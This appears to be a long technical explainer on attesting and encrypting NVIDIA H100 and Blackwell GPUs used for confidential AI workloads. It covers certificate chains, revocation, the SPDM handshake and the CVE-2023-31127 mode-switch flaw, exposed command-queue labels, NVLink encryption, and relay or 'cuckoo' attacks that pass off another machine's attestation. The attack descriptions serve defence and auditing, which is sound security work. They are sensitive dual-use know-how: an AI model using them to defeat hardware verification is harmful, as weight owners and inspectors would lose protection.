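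Next, the verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). NVIDIA's server returns a signed answer for each one: good, revoked or unknown. Revocation is important for device keys because their certificates may effectively never expire. A sample result in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* includes a GPU certificate chain with an expiry date of December 31, 9999.

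The verifier then sends a 32-byte nonce, which it has to choose itself, and asks for the report. If the host chose the nonce, it could request a report on Monday while the GPU was running approved firmware, install an older version with a known flaw on Tuesday, and present Monday's report with its matching nonce on Wednesday. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the company's software generates a nonce if the calling program doesn't supply one. That is fine for a program checking its own GPU, but an outsider relying on the result needs to supply the nonce.

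The GPU returns its 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and VBIOS (start-up firmware stored on the card), all signed with the attestation key. If the signature is valid, the verifier uses the version details to download two reference manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. These are signed files that list the permitted measurement values. NVIDIA generates one for each driver or VBIOS build, and anyone can look them up on a public server under names that contain the version number, as an IETF wiki page shows. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier again checks against its own copy of the root and for revocations. The verifier then compares the GPU's measurements with the permitted values. If everything matches, the user of the confidential virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work.

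### Five dishonest answers

Suppose the verifier sends the nonce 9B4E (real nonces are much longer), and an honest GPU with current firmware would return the value C07A in measurement record 12. The table shows five ways to cheat.

| Dishonest answer | What looks right | What rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made key: a laptop signs a report with 9B4E and C07A, and supplies five certificates of its own | Nonce, signature, measurements | Certificate chain: it does not lead to the verifier's copy of NVIDIA's root |
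| Old report: the host resends last month's genuine report, with the nonce 27D1 | Certificate chain, signature, measurements | Nonce: 27D1 is not 9B4E |
| Edited measurements: the GPU reports E318 in record 12, and the host changes it to C07A | Certificate chain, nonce, measurements | Signature: it does not fit the altered report |
| Revoked chip: a genuine GPU, whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked, answers correctly | Certificate signatures, nonce, report signature, measurements | Revocation query: the answer is "revoked" |
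| Outdated firmware: a genuine GPU truthfully reports an old version, with 5D90 in record 12 | Everything, since 5D90 is the right value for that version | Revocation query on the old manifest, if NVIDIA has revoked it; otherwise only the customer's own rule |

In the third case, the host edits the report because the true value would not match the manifest. If the host had left E318 unchanged, the signature would have been valid, but the verifier would have found the mismatch.

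A GPU can pass attestation while running outdated firmware. The verifier downloads the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports, so a match shows only that the GPU is running an unmodified copy of some NVIDIA release, which may be years old. NVIDIA's list of results includes the driver and VBIOS version numbers, but no check that either is the latest or meets a minimum. A customer who wants to exclude versions with known flaws therefore has to write a rule about version numbers, which the customer can trust because they are part of the signed report.

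NVIDIA can also exclude a version for everyone by revoking the certificate on its manifest. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says affected users must switch to an unrevoked version. Every machine still running the old version starts to fail attestation at once, so NVIDIA may reasonably hesitate to revoke a certificate over a minor flaw. A milder status, "certificate hold", marks early-access software. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the company's remote verification service accepted GPUs running such software by default until December 2024, when it began to require customers to opt in.

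A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA can repair a Hopper GPU by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so NVIDIA warns that a repaired GPU may fail with a measurement mismatch. The error looks much like the one for altered firmware. An administrator who has seen several false alarms may be tempted to ignore the next one, but updating the driver is safer.

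### Attacks on the verifier

An attacker who can change the verifier doesn't need to forge a report. With NVIDIA's default settings, the verifier runs on the same system as the GPU, normally inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. An attacker who controlled that virtual machine could replace the stored root certificate or make the verifier always return "pass". The addresses the verifier uses to fetch manifests and revocation responses are ordinary settings, so the attacker could change those too. Changing the addresses would not be enough on its own, because the verifier checks signatures on what it downloads.

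The main defence is to attest the verifier as well. The CPU measures the confidential virtual machine when it starts and signs a report, which a remote customer can use to check that the measured software includes an unmodified verifier. Without a trustworthy virtual machine, the host may have written the program that checks the GPU. This is one reason why Intel says, in the documentation for its verification service, that checking only the GPU does not provide a complete confidential computing solution.

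The CPU's report describes the virtual machine at start-up, but people may have access to the machine later. *EnclaveX* gives the example of an administrator of Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. The administrator can open a command line with full privileges inside a running confidential virtual machine. The EnclaveX system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disables the functions that would let the administrator copy the application's memory.

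A sound verifier can still apply a bad policy. Customers can write their own acceptance policy in Rego, and NVIDIA's software then bases its verdict on that policy instead of its standard overall result. *Configuring attestation* prints a short example meant to require that every device is a GPU with matching measurements. The measurement result is the string "success" or "fail", but the example only tests whether the field counts as true. In Rego any value other than `false` does, so the policy as printed would accept "fail". It also doesn't check the nonce, signatures, revocation or version numbers. A safer policy would compare the field with "success", add the missing checks, and require that secure boot is on and debugging is off, both of which appear in the results.

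### Local checks and signed results

A customer can verify the GPU's evidence locally, in their own program, though that program still needs manifests and revocation responses from NVIDIA. Alternatively, the customer can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result token. NVIDIA runs NRAS in a cloud enclave that it describes as secure and attested, and it labels this option the most secure in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

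The remote service is safer against an attacker who has taken over the customer's machine, because the attacker can't change the program that makes the decision. But it is less private, because NVIDIA collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity with each request. NVIDIA's terms for the product (2026) list a "device unique identity key pair" among the information it may collect. Taken literally, this would include the private key, which would let NVIDIA impersonate the chip. Careless drafting seems much more likely, because verification needs only the public key.

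A treaty inspector could verify a GPU's evidence on a separate computer instead of using the remote service or the owner's machine. NVIDIA's software can read the evidence from a file, so the inspector could send a nonce, receive the evidence and check it there. The inspector would still depend on NVIDIA for the root certificate, the manifests and the list of revoked chips.

The remote service's token may pass through the machine under examination on its way to whoever will act on it, so an attacker could try to alter it. According to NVIDIA, the token consists of one overall result for the request and a separately signed result for each device. The overall part contains hashes of the device results, so an attacker can't replace one GPU's failing result with another's passing result. Changing "false" to "true" invalidates the signature. If the recipient chose a nonce for the request and compares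 it with the one in the token, it can detect an old token with a genuine pass. The recipient also has to count the devices, because a host with eight GPUs might submit evidence for only the seven that will pass.

Somebody who stole the service's signing key could bypass all of these checks by issuing a passing token for any machine, including one with no GPU. A key extracted from one H100 lets a thief impersonate only that chip, so the service's key is a much more valuable target.

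Often an attacker doesn't need to forge the attestation result, because the customer's software doesn't check it. NVIDIA's main verification function returns a code showing whether attestation passed, failed or hit an error, but a program that doesn't check the code can carry on after a failure. By default, Intel's service issues a signed token even if the evidence fails the customer's policies, and records in the token which policies matched. A program that checks only for a valid Intel signature would accept a machine that had failed those policies.

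The best remedy is to keep the model weights encrypted until the machine passes attestation, so that a program that ignores a failed check cannot run the model. NVIDIA describes this arrangement for containers (packaged programs), using a key server called Trustee. The customer has to run the key server somewhere the GPU's host cannot control.

### When the revocation service does not answer

The host usually controls the network connection, so it can block a revocation query. Suppose NVIDIA has revoked a chip after learning that somebody extracted its key. If the customer's verifier treats a missing answer as "good", the thief can get the revoked key accepted by blocking the query. By default, NVIDIA requires every answer to be "good" and to contain the nonce from that query, according to its *Evidence Policy*. The remote service returns an error and no usable result if it can't get an answer.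 The main risk is that developers of customers' own software will treat an unreachable server as a temporary glitch and let the machine start anyway.

With strict verification, an outage at NVIDIA or a cut cable can stop a data center from starting new confidential workloads. For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of manifests and revocation answers on the customer's premises.

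Stored revocation answers can go out of date. The example answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is dated 5:56 a.m. on September 11, 2024, with the next update due at the same time the following day. If NVIDIA had revoked the chip at 7:00 on the first morning, a verifier using the stored answer could have kept accepting the chip for almost 23 hours. A site that relies on stored answers also has to stop requiring a fresh nonce in each one, which lets an attacker replay an old "good" answer. NVIDIA recommends encrypted connections in that case, but describes them as only a partial mitigation. Its product terms require companies that store results for their own customers to report revocations to them promptly and to publish how often they refresh their copies.

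Refusing to start during an outage is probably right for a model developer whose weights are worth billions. A company running less sensitive work might accept day-old answers for chips it has already checked, which limits the delay to one day instead of leaving it indefinite.

### What NVIDIA has not documented

It isn't clear which processor inside the H100 signs the report. According to a 2023 talk at an NVIDIA conference, the FSP does. According to NVIDIA's patents, it is another processor, SEC2, which Gu and colleagues say is the only component that can reach the device identity key. Yet the certificate for that key corresponds to the boot code of a third processor, the GSP. Gu and colleagues think the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is true for a customer who trusts the whole chip, but someone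 judging how serious a newly discovered firmware bug is would want to know whether the affected processor can use the key.

It is also unclear what some measurements cover. Someone who had worked through the whole sequence asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The driver runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot easily measure it. One plausible answer is that these values cover the GPU firmware that NVIDIA packages with each driver release. If so, a customer who wants assurance about the driver has to get it from the CPU's report on the virtual machine.

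### Blackwell, Vera Rubin and other makers

NVIDIA's remote service has supported Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, since January 2025, but *GPU Claims*, part of the company's documentation, still describes the architecture check as accepting only Hopper or the older Ampere generation. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, which the FSP does on Hopper. They interpret this as NVIDIA moving early security functions into SEC2.

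The order of key exchange and attestation may also have changed. On the H100, the driver and GPU agree on encryption keys before attestation, and the user decides afterwards whether to mark the GPU ready. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes B200 GPUs that release their session keys only after the certificate chain passes. If this is accurate, software could not simply ignore a failed check and use the GPU. But the paper measured speed on eight B200s and assumed the security mechanisms worked, so it doesn't establish that the GPU itself enforces the rule.

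Apple uses the Blackwell version. In June 2026 it announced that Private Cloud Compute, its service for handling AI requests from Apple devices, would run outside its own data centers for the first time. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the service combines NVIDIA's GPU protections, Intel TDX on the CPUs and Google's Titan chip. Because these components come from three companies, a verifier has to combine evidence that is in different formats and leads to different root keys. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common result token for Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. The document is still a draft, but its authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, which makes adoption more likely.

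Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, extends the protected area from a single server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. A verifier would need to check all 108 processors and the network switches, and establish that they belong to the same rack. A good report from each device would not be enough, because an attacker might include a genuine GPU from another rack in place of a compromised one. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list binding the components together among the problems the industry still has to solve, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. NVIDIA's result format already has an optional field for the physical connections between GPUs and switches, which might help a verifier confirm the layout.

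NVIDIA now also sells the technology for machines that a customer controls directly, without a virtual machine, under the name Confidential Bare Metal. The customer operates and verifies the whole environment and doesn't have to trust the company that owns the building. A model developer renting hardware abroad is in a similar position. The arrangement would suit a treaty inspector badly, because the inspected party would control all the software.

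For other makers, evidence that a server can be attested doesn't establish that its accelerator can be. AMD's SEV-SNP protects and attests virtual machines on AMD's CPUs. Gu and colleagues used it to connect to NVIDIA GPUs, so their work doesn't show that AMD's own Instinct accelerators can sign comparable reports. Google's work with Apple also uses NVIDIA GPUs, so it doesn't show whether Titan identifies each TPU or only the server. A 2023 research design for Graphcore's AI chip, the IPU, is a clearer example of a different approach because it put the confidential-computing protections inside the accelerator itself.

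A buyer comparing these products should ask whether every accelerator has its own certified key, whether an outside customer can send it a nonce, and whether the maker publishes reference values and revocations. If only the cloud operator can run the check, the customer still has to trust the operator.

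## Protecting the messages between host and accelerator

An H100 can pass attestation and then receive altered commands, because the attestation report covers only the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration. The weights, prompts and commands that follow travel over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its add-on devices. On the H100 they also pass through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that the host can read and write. A hostile hypervisor could wait for the verifier to accept the report and then change the data in the buffer. This requires only software control of the host, while tampering with the PCIe wiring requires special hardware and physical access to the server.

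Some devices support attestation but don't protect the messages that follow it. The commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for certain network devices can read certificates, challenge the device and collect measurements, but they can't establish encryption keys. An administrator can use the signed measurements to check such a device's firmware, but has to protect its traffic some other way.

Signing every message would be too slow for a GPU, so the host and GPU agree on secret session keys, then use them to encrypt each message and attach a tag that works like a MAC. Agreeing on the keys is difficult because it happens over the same link that the attacker may control.

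### The SPDM handshake

The H100 does this with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry consortium DMTF. The end that opens the exchange is the requester and the end that answers is the responder. Here the requester is NVIDIA's driver, running inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, and the responder is the GPU. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, describe the handshake with certificates, in which both ends keep a transcript of the messages so far:

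| Step | What the two ends send | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Protocol version, features and algorithms | Incompatible settings; the GPU's later signature exposes tampering with the choices |
| Key exchange | From the driver: a temporary public number and a 32-byte nonce | An attacker reusing the GPU's response from an old handshake |
| Response | From the GPU: its own temporary public number and nonce, a signature over the transcript, and an HMAC | An impostor or middleman posing as the GPU |
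| Finish | From the driver: an HMAC over the transcript, plus a signature if the GPU requires one | A stranger completing a handshake that the driver began; with the signature, an impostor posing as the driver |
| Finish response | From the GPU: an HMAC over the transcript | The two ends continuing with different keys or different records of the handshake |

In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the host and accelerator use the temporary numbers to compute a shared secret that never crosses the link. A toy version starts from two public numbers, 2 and 29.

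- **Driver.** It picks the secret 5, computes 2⁵ = 32, and sends the remainder after division by 29, which is 3.
- **GPU.** It picks the secret 12, computes 2¹² = 4,096, and sends the remainder, 7.
- **Shared secret.** The driver computes 7⁵ = 16,807 and the GPU computes 3¹² = 531,441. Both leave a remainder of 16.

An eavesdropper sees 3 and 7 but needs either the 5 or the 12 to compute 16. Trial and error would find one of them when the numbers are this small. NVIDIA's driver uses a 384-bit elliptic curve, and nobody has published a practical method for recovering the secret numbers at that size.

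Diffie–Hellman alone doesn't stop an attacker who sits between the driver and the GPU. Suppose the attacker picks the secret 9, which gives the public number 19, and sends 19 to both ends in place of their own public numbers. The attacker now shares the secret 21 with the driver and 20 with the GPU, and could decrypt, change and re-encrypt everything that passes. The GPU's signature prevents this. The GPU signs a transcript that records 19 as the number it received, but the driver's transcript records 3 as the number it sent, so the signature fails the driver's check. The attacker can't produce a valid signature for the driver's transcript without the GPU's private key.

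The same signature reveals whether an attacker changed the negotiation to get weaker encryption. NVIDIA's driver leaves little to negotiate anyway. Its source file *SPDM Object Module* offers a single set of algorithms and checks that the connection has the expected settings before continuing.

Temporary secrets also limit the damage from a stolen signing key. If both ends erase them after the handshake, an attacker who extracts the GPU's signing key next year still can't decrypt traffic recorded today.

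A signature proves the GPU's identity only if the certificate behind it is genuine, but NVIDIA's driver doesn't check the certificate chain during the handshake. Its checking function accepts any chain, and according to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for this step. An impostor with a fake certificate could therefore set up a working encrypted session. Holding back the weights until attestation passes guards against this only if the verifier checks the same chain that the driver used in the handshake. Otherwise, a middleman could use a fake certificate for the handshake and forward the GPU's genuine one later.

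The driver opens the session early in the GPU's start-up. It encrypts every boot command after that point, according to a reply in *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots* on NVIDIA's developer forum. From the session's master secret, the driver and GPU derive separate keys for different processors, purposes and directions. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for one H100, 32 of which protect bulk copies. Because each direction has its own keys, an attacker can't send the GPU's own message back to it as if the driver had written it. The driver can retrieve the master secret from the SPDM software only once, and the software then erases its copy.

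### One-way and mutual authentication

In the basic handshake, only the GPU proves its identity. The driver's HMAC shows that the same party started and finished the handshake, but doesn't identify that party. If the GPU also requires a signature from the driver, the authentication is mutual.

One-way authentication is usually enough for a cloud customer, who mainly needs to know that the weights are going to a genuine GPU. A hostile host could open its own session, but that session would have different keys, which couldn't decrypt the customer's traffic. But a GPU that accepts commands from a regulator or licensor must verify who sent them, and a one-way handshake provides no evidence of the sender's identity.

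NVIDIA's driver has a mutual authentication option that the company can enable when it builds the software. It isn't clear which released versions use it. It would also prove little unless the driver's private key stayed secret, which is hard to ensure in software that anyone can download and reverse-engineer.

### A flaw between two modes

SPDM can authenticate devices using certificates, public keys that the manufacturer installs in each device's partner, or a pre-shared key, which is a secret the manufacturer gives to both devices. In the pre-shared-key mode, a device authenticates itself by showing that it knows the secret, so authentication should always be mutual. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) models the three modes separately and proves their main security properties.

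A device can support several modes at once, so the 2024 analysis covered all of them in one model. It used Tamarin, a program that takes a description of a protocol and a security property, then searches for a proof or an attack. The attacker in the model can read, drop, alter and insert any message, and can get false certificates issued in the names of honest devices, but can't break the cryptography. The full model has 71 rules describing the steps that devices and attackers can take, and 42 lemmas, which are statements for Tamarin to check. Thirteen of the lemmas express the main security properties, and the rest help with the proofs or test that the model behaves sensibly.

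Tamarin found an attack that completely broke authentication in the pre-shared-key mode. An attacker with no keys could begin a session in the certificate mode, where the requester may be anonymous, and finish it in the pre-shared-key mode, where finishing counts as proof of knowing the pre-shared key. The responder kept no record of how the session had begun, so it checked the final step with keys it had just agreed with the attacker and accepted the attacker as its trusted partner. The earlier proofs were correct for each mode on its own but didn't cover sessions that switched modes.

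Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, and found that a Rust version was vulnerable too. The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database. DMTF released a patch about two months after receiving the report.

According to NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, the flaw is not in the SPDM specification, but Cremers and colleagues say the specification allowed the switch between modes. The researchers' account is more convincing, because version 1.2 never fully set out the permitted order of steps, and DMTF added explicit checks to the next version. The NIST record also lists the affected versions of libspdm as those before 2.3.1, but it mentions a patch in 2.3.2, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on 2.3.1 itself. Auditors should therefore treat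 2.3.1 as vulnerable.

A small fix is to have the responder record whether a session began with a pre-shared key and reject a final step that doesn't match. With this rule in the model, Tamarin proved mutual authentication and secrecy of the handshake keys in all three modes, as well as the integrity of measurements. The proofs took less than three hours on a computing cluster, after three to four months of work on the model.

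These proofs cover the protocol, not any particular company's code, which could still contain a memory error or leak a key. Cremers and colleagues warn that manufacturers can add their own commands to SPDM, and that one badly designed command could undo most of the guarantees. They also recommend recording the exact mode, because a yes-or-no record of whether pre-shared keys were used doesn't distinguish certificates from public keys installed in advance.

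Nobody has shown that any GPU used the affected mode. According to NIST, the flaw matters only for responders that support both kinds of session and require mutual authentication. NVIDIA's driver sets the maximum number of pre-shared-key sessions to zero, which suggests that its GPUs don't need the mode. This isn't conclusive, because an attacker would replace the driver, and the GPU's firmware, which isn't public, controls which sessions are accepted.

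### What the H100 encrypts and what it leaves readable

The H100 encrypts traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that hides the content and adds a tag to reveal changes. Each message uses a counter value. If the driver has sent 41 messages on a channel, the next one must use 42. If a hostile host inserts a recording of message 17, the GPU checks it against counter 42 and the tag doesn't match. If the host deletes message 42, message 43 fails in the same way. Gu and colleagues found that each channel of the H100's copy engines, which move bulk data, has its own counters for each direction.

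The commands that manage the GPU are less well protected. They go through a queue in the staging buffer, which Gu and colleagues inspected from the hypervisor. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the labels around it readable, including a sequence number, a length, and pointers to the next read and write positions. For longer commands, an observer can often infer the type from the length alone.

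A hostile host can also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues conclude that this could make the GPU run commands out of order, repeat one or skip one, even though the host can't read or rewrite any of them. A host can always stop the GPU, but skipping a command without the driver detecting it is worse. If the skipped command restricted access to some memory and the next one put data there, the data would be less protected than intended.

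Gu and colleagues don't describe a successful attack of this kind, so it isn't clear how well one would work in practice. If the GPU ties the encryption of each command to its place in the sequence, as the copy engines do for data, it would reject a repeated or reordered command, and a skipped command would cause an error when the next one arrived. The exposed pointers are still a weakness, and the recommended remedy is to encrypt the labels too.

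Clearing memory has a related problem. The driver signs its commands to wipe memory, so the host can't alter them. However, the security processor that wipes the memory can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, and it reports completion with an unprotected signal. A host that faked this signal could lead the driver to treat memory as empty while it still held a customer's data.

Some information leaks through timing. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. A host watching the queue could therefore estimate a transfer's size and learn something about the workload's activity, but this doesn't let it forge messages.

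The host could bypass the encrypted queue if it could reach the GPU's control registers directly. A firewall in the GPU blocks most of this access. Turning protection on reduced the share of register reads that returned a value other than zero or an error from 7.94% to 0.02%. That leaves 1,042 readable positions whose purpose NVIDIA hasn't fully documented.

Gu and colleagues couldn't confirm how the H100 protects model weights and other user data, because the part of NVIDIA's software that sends them is closed source. They infer that the data is encrypted with the session keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* supports this for the newer B200. While 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the host, a probe on the decryption software counted 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB, about what one would expect if all the data was encrypted.

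The H100 findings come from driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, so later software may differ. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA's product security team but mention no reply. They noticed that recent drivers have separate keys for wiping memory, whereas earlier ones reused a general key. One of the new keys is for encryption but was still unused, which may mean NVIDIA plans to encrypt the wiping commands as well.

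### Link encryption and trusted devices

Software encryption through a staging buffer slows the GPU. On the B200, the time to submit one piece of work rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A well-configured server still lost only about 1–3% of its speed when running models, but unsuitable settings raised the loss to 30–40%. An operator who saw the larger loss might well switch the protection off.

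Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), an addition to the PCIe standard, encrypts packets in hardware at each end of the link, so software doesn't have to choose which fields to protect. SPDM supplies the keys. A Linux patch described in *PCI/TSM: Add secure SPDM DOE mailbox* (Kardashevskiy, 2025) sends the IDE keys through an SPDM session. In *Rust implementation of SPDM*, a discussion among Linux developers, Gunthorpe (2026) argues that a Diffie–Hellman session is the only way to create the shared secret and keep out a man-in-the-middle attacker.

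The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs which virtual machine may use the device, something link encryption doesn't settle. A trusted component on the processor side checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the confidential virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the GPU. Once accepted, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Its packets carry a mark that identifies them as trusted, and the processor's memory hardware blocks any access outside the permitted area.

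Direct access would make the staging buffer unnecessary. NVIDIA could then move the command queue, including its pointers, into private memory that the host can't access. That would be a more thorough fix than encrypting the exposed labels one at a time.

In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) described three flaws in the IDE specification itself. In certain conditions, an attacker with low-level access to the link could make a receiver accept old or incorrect data, in one case by reordering packets. AMD and Intel confirmed that they were affected. CERT lists NVIDIA as unaffected without explaining why. One possible reason is that its GPUs weren't yet using IDE. The standards body has drafted a correction for future PCIe versions, which manufacturers can also apply to some existing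 systems.

AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives the reordering flaw a severity score of only 1.8 out of 10. The score is low partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the machine, which a chip's owner already has.

In 2026 these standards were only beginning to reach GPU servers. Intel and AMD have designed processor support, called TDX Connect and SEV-TIO respectively, and Linux 6.19 added initial support for IDE and device authentication in February. But according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, cited by Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on encrypted transfers through staging buffers. B200 tests published in June showed the same arrangement with a later driver, 595.71.05. Since support in one component isn't enough, a buyer should ask whether IDE and TDISP are working in the exact combination of processor, GPU and software on offer.

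### Traffic between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange data over fast NVIDIA connections called NVLink and through switches called NVSwitches. An attacker who can tap these connections doesn't need to attack PCIe. On the H100, a mode called Protected PCIe lets one confidential virtual machine use several GPUs, but it encrypts only the PCIe traffic. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed. This is acceptable if the customer trusts everyone with physical access to the server, but a chip's owner could tap the NVLink traffic without extracting any key.

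Encrypting NVLink requires keys between GPUs as well as between each GPU and the processor. If every pair of GPUs has its own key, as Gu and colleagues describe, eight GPUs need 28 keys and a rack of 72 needs 2,556. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a small unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU copies it from there and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured a total slowdown from confidential computing of about 1.5% when running a large model on four B200s and about 3% on eight. Training on eight slowed by 10–13%, entirely because of encrypted communication between GPUs. Confidential computing also disables a feature that lets a switch send the same data to several GPUs at once. Speed tests can't show whether Blackwell leaves any NVLink commands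 or labels readable, as the H100 does on PCIe.

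## Genuine attestation passed off as another machine's

Encryption between a processor and its GPU doesn't protect a customer whose connection ends at the wrong machine. Suppose a model developer rents machine A, whose owner wants to copy the developer's weights and runs it without memory protection. The owner can also use machine B, a genuine confidential machine with current firmware.

1. The developer's verifier sends machine A the nonce 4D7A.
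2. Machine A forwards 4D7A to machine B.
3. Machine B puts 4D7A into a report about its own state, signs the report and returns it.
4. Machine A passes the report to the verifier as its own.
5. The verifier accepts the report and sends machine A the key that decrypts the weights.

Machine B's certificates chain to the right root and haven't been revoked, its signature is valid, its measurements match the reference values, and the nonce is fresh. But the verifier wrongly concludes that machine A is protected, because the nonce doesn't establish which machine is at the other end of the connection.

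This relay attack requires no stolen key and no flaw in machine B. The owner only needs a program on A that forwards messages, and B can be a machine that the owner rents by the hour. The verifier errs by sending the secret to whoever delivered the report. If the verifier encrypted the secret so that only the software inside B could read it, the owner would gain nothing by forwarding messages, unless the owner could also break into B.

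### The cuckoo attack

Parno described this problem for ordinary PCs in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008). Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and, on request, signs hashes of the software the computer loads. In Parno's scenario, a user checks a PC for malware by connecting a small trusted device to it. Malware on the PC forwards the device's challenge to a computer the attacker owns, whose TPM signs an accurate report of that computer's clean software. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, because the attacker substitutes one TPM for another as a cuckoo substitutes its own egg. The TPM's certificate doesn't expose the swap, since it proves only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM.

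An older version of this trick is the chess grandmaster problem, which Parno cites. In it, a novice plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other, and neither grandmaster can tell from the moves who chose them.

Parno wrote the user's reasoning as six logical rules. One is that if a computer reports that a certain TPM is installed in it, then it is. For a PC with malware, the six rules prove both that the PC is trustworthy and that it isn't. Parno argues that the rule about the reported TPM has to change, so that the user learns which TPM is in the computer from a source other than the computer.

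Two apparently easier defences fail. Disconnecting the PC from the network stops the malware from reaching the second TPM, but the attacker owns that TPM and can extract its private key and install it in the malware, so the malware no longer needs the network. Rejecting slow responses fails because the delay from relaying messages to the second TPM can be small compared with the time a TPM takes to respond. TPMs at the time took half a second or more to identify themselves, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the Earth about four times.

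Parno considered a dedicated port on the computer, wired directly to the TPM, the strongest solution, but doubted that manufacturers would add one. The best practical choice was to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case, for the user to type into the checking device. For accelerators, the nearest equivalent is a register of which device keys belong in which server. A verifier with this register would reject a report from any GPU not listed for machine A, but would still accept a relayed report from the right GPU if someone had moved that GPU to another building.

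### A GPU report from a different computer

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind with an NVIDIA GPU. They had already extracted a signing key from an Intel server processor, so they could sign a TDX report for software that ran without any protection. They then attacked dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running packaged programs in TDX virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and it passed. A tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built on dstack, ran unprotected while their users would have seen valid attestation.

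The GPU in the other computer was genuine, and its report about itself was true. The team did not extract a key from any NVIDIA GPU. The attack broke NVIDIA's assumption about the host, which is that a protected virtual machine requests the GPU's report and then sends its data only to that GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many machines, therefore calls the processor the trust anchor when a GPU is in confidential mode. The verifier learns from the processor's report whether the protected virtual machine exists. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge that report, the verifier had no evidence connecting the GPU to the workload.

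Getting access to the second GPU is probably the easy part of the attack. Anyone who rents a confidential GPU can have it sign any nonce, so an attacker could rent one for as long as the verifier keeps requesting attestations. The attack would fail if the customer encrypted the weights to a key that existed only inside the GPU, because the unprotected computer couldn't decrypt them. But on the H100, the encrypted session runs between the GPU and the driver in the virtual machine, so the customer has to trust the CPU with the weights before they reach the GPU.

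### Putting the session's key into the report

A TDX report has 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine can fill. Binding most commonly uses them for a hash of the public key that the virtual machine uses for its connection with the customer. Suppose the hash of B's key is 8E0F and the hash of A's is 51C3. If A forwards B's report but uses its own key for the connection, the verifier finds 8E0F in the report but gets 51C3 when it hashes the connection's key, so it rejects A. If A presents B's public key instead, it can't complete the connection, because it doesn't have B's private key.

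This stops the simple relay only if the private key never leaves B's protected memory and trustworthy software filled in the 64 bytes. For a TDX virtual machine, the verifier can check the software because the same report contains measurements of it.

The method doesn't transfer easily to a GPU. A customer could use the hash of the session key as the GPU's nonce, but the GPU signs whatever nonce the driver passes on, so the owner of machine A could send the same hash to machine B's GPU and get a valid report containing it.

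### Attestation before, during and after the TLS handshake

Customers usually connect to a remote machine with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Attested TLS adds attestation, so that the customer knows the encrypted connection ends inside an approved machine. As in SPDM, the two ends first agree on a shared secret, and the server then proves its identity by signing the messages so far.

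*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) examines when the server should sign its evidence, using ProVerif, which searches for attacks on a protocol much as Tamarin does. It covers relays as well as diversion attacks, in which an attacker steers the connection to a different machine running identical software.

| When the server signs the evidence | Known attacks | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
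| Before the handshake | Replay and diversion | The deployment, which needs an extra authority to issue certificates, and the software that uses TLS |
| During the handshake | Relay and diversion | TLS itself, and the software that uses it |
| After the handshake | None | Only the software that uses TLS |

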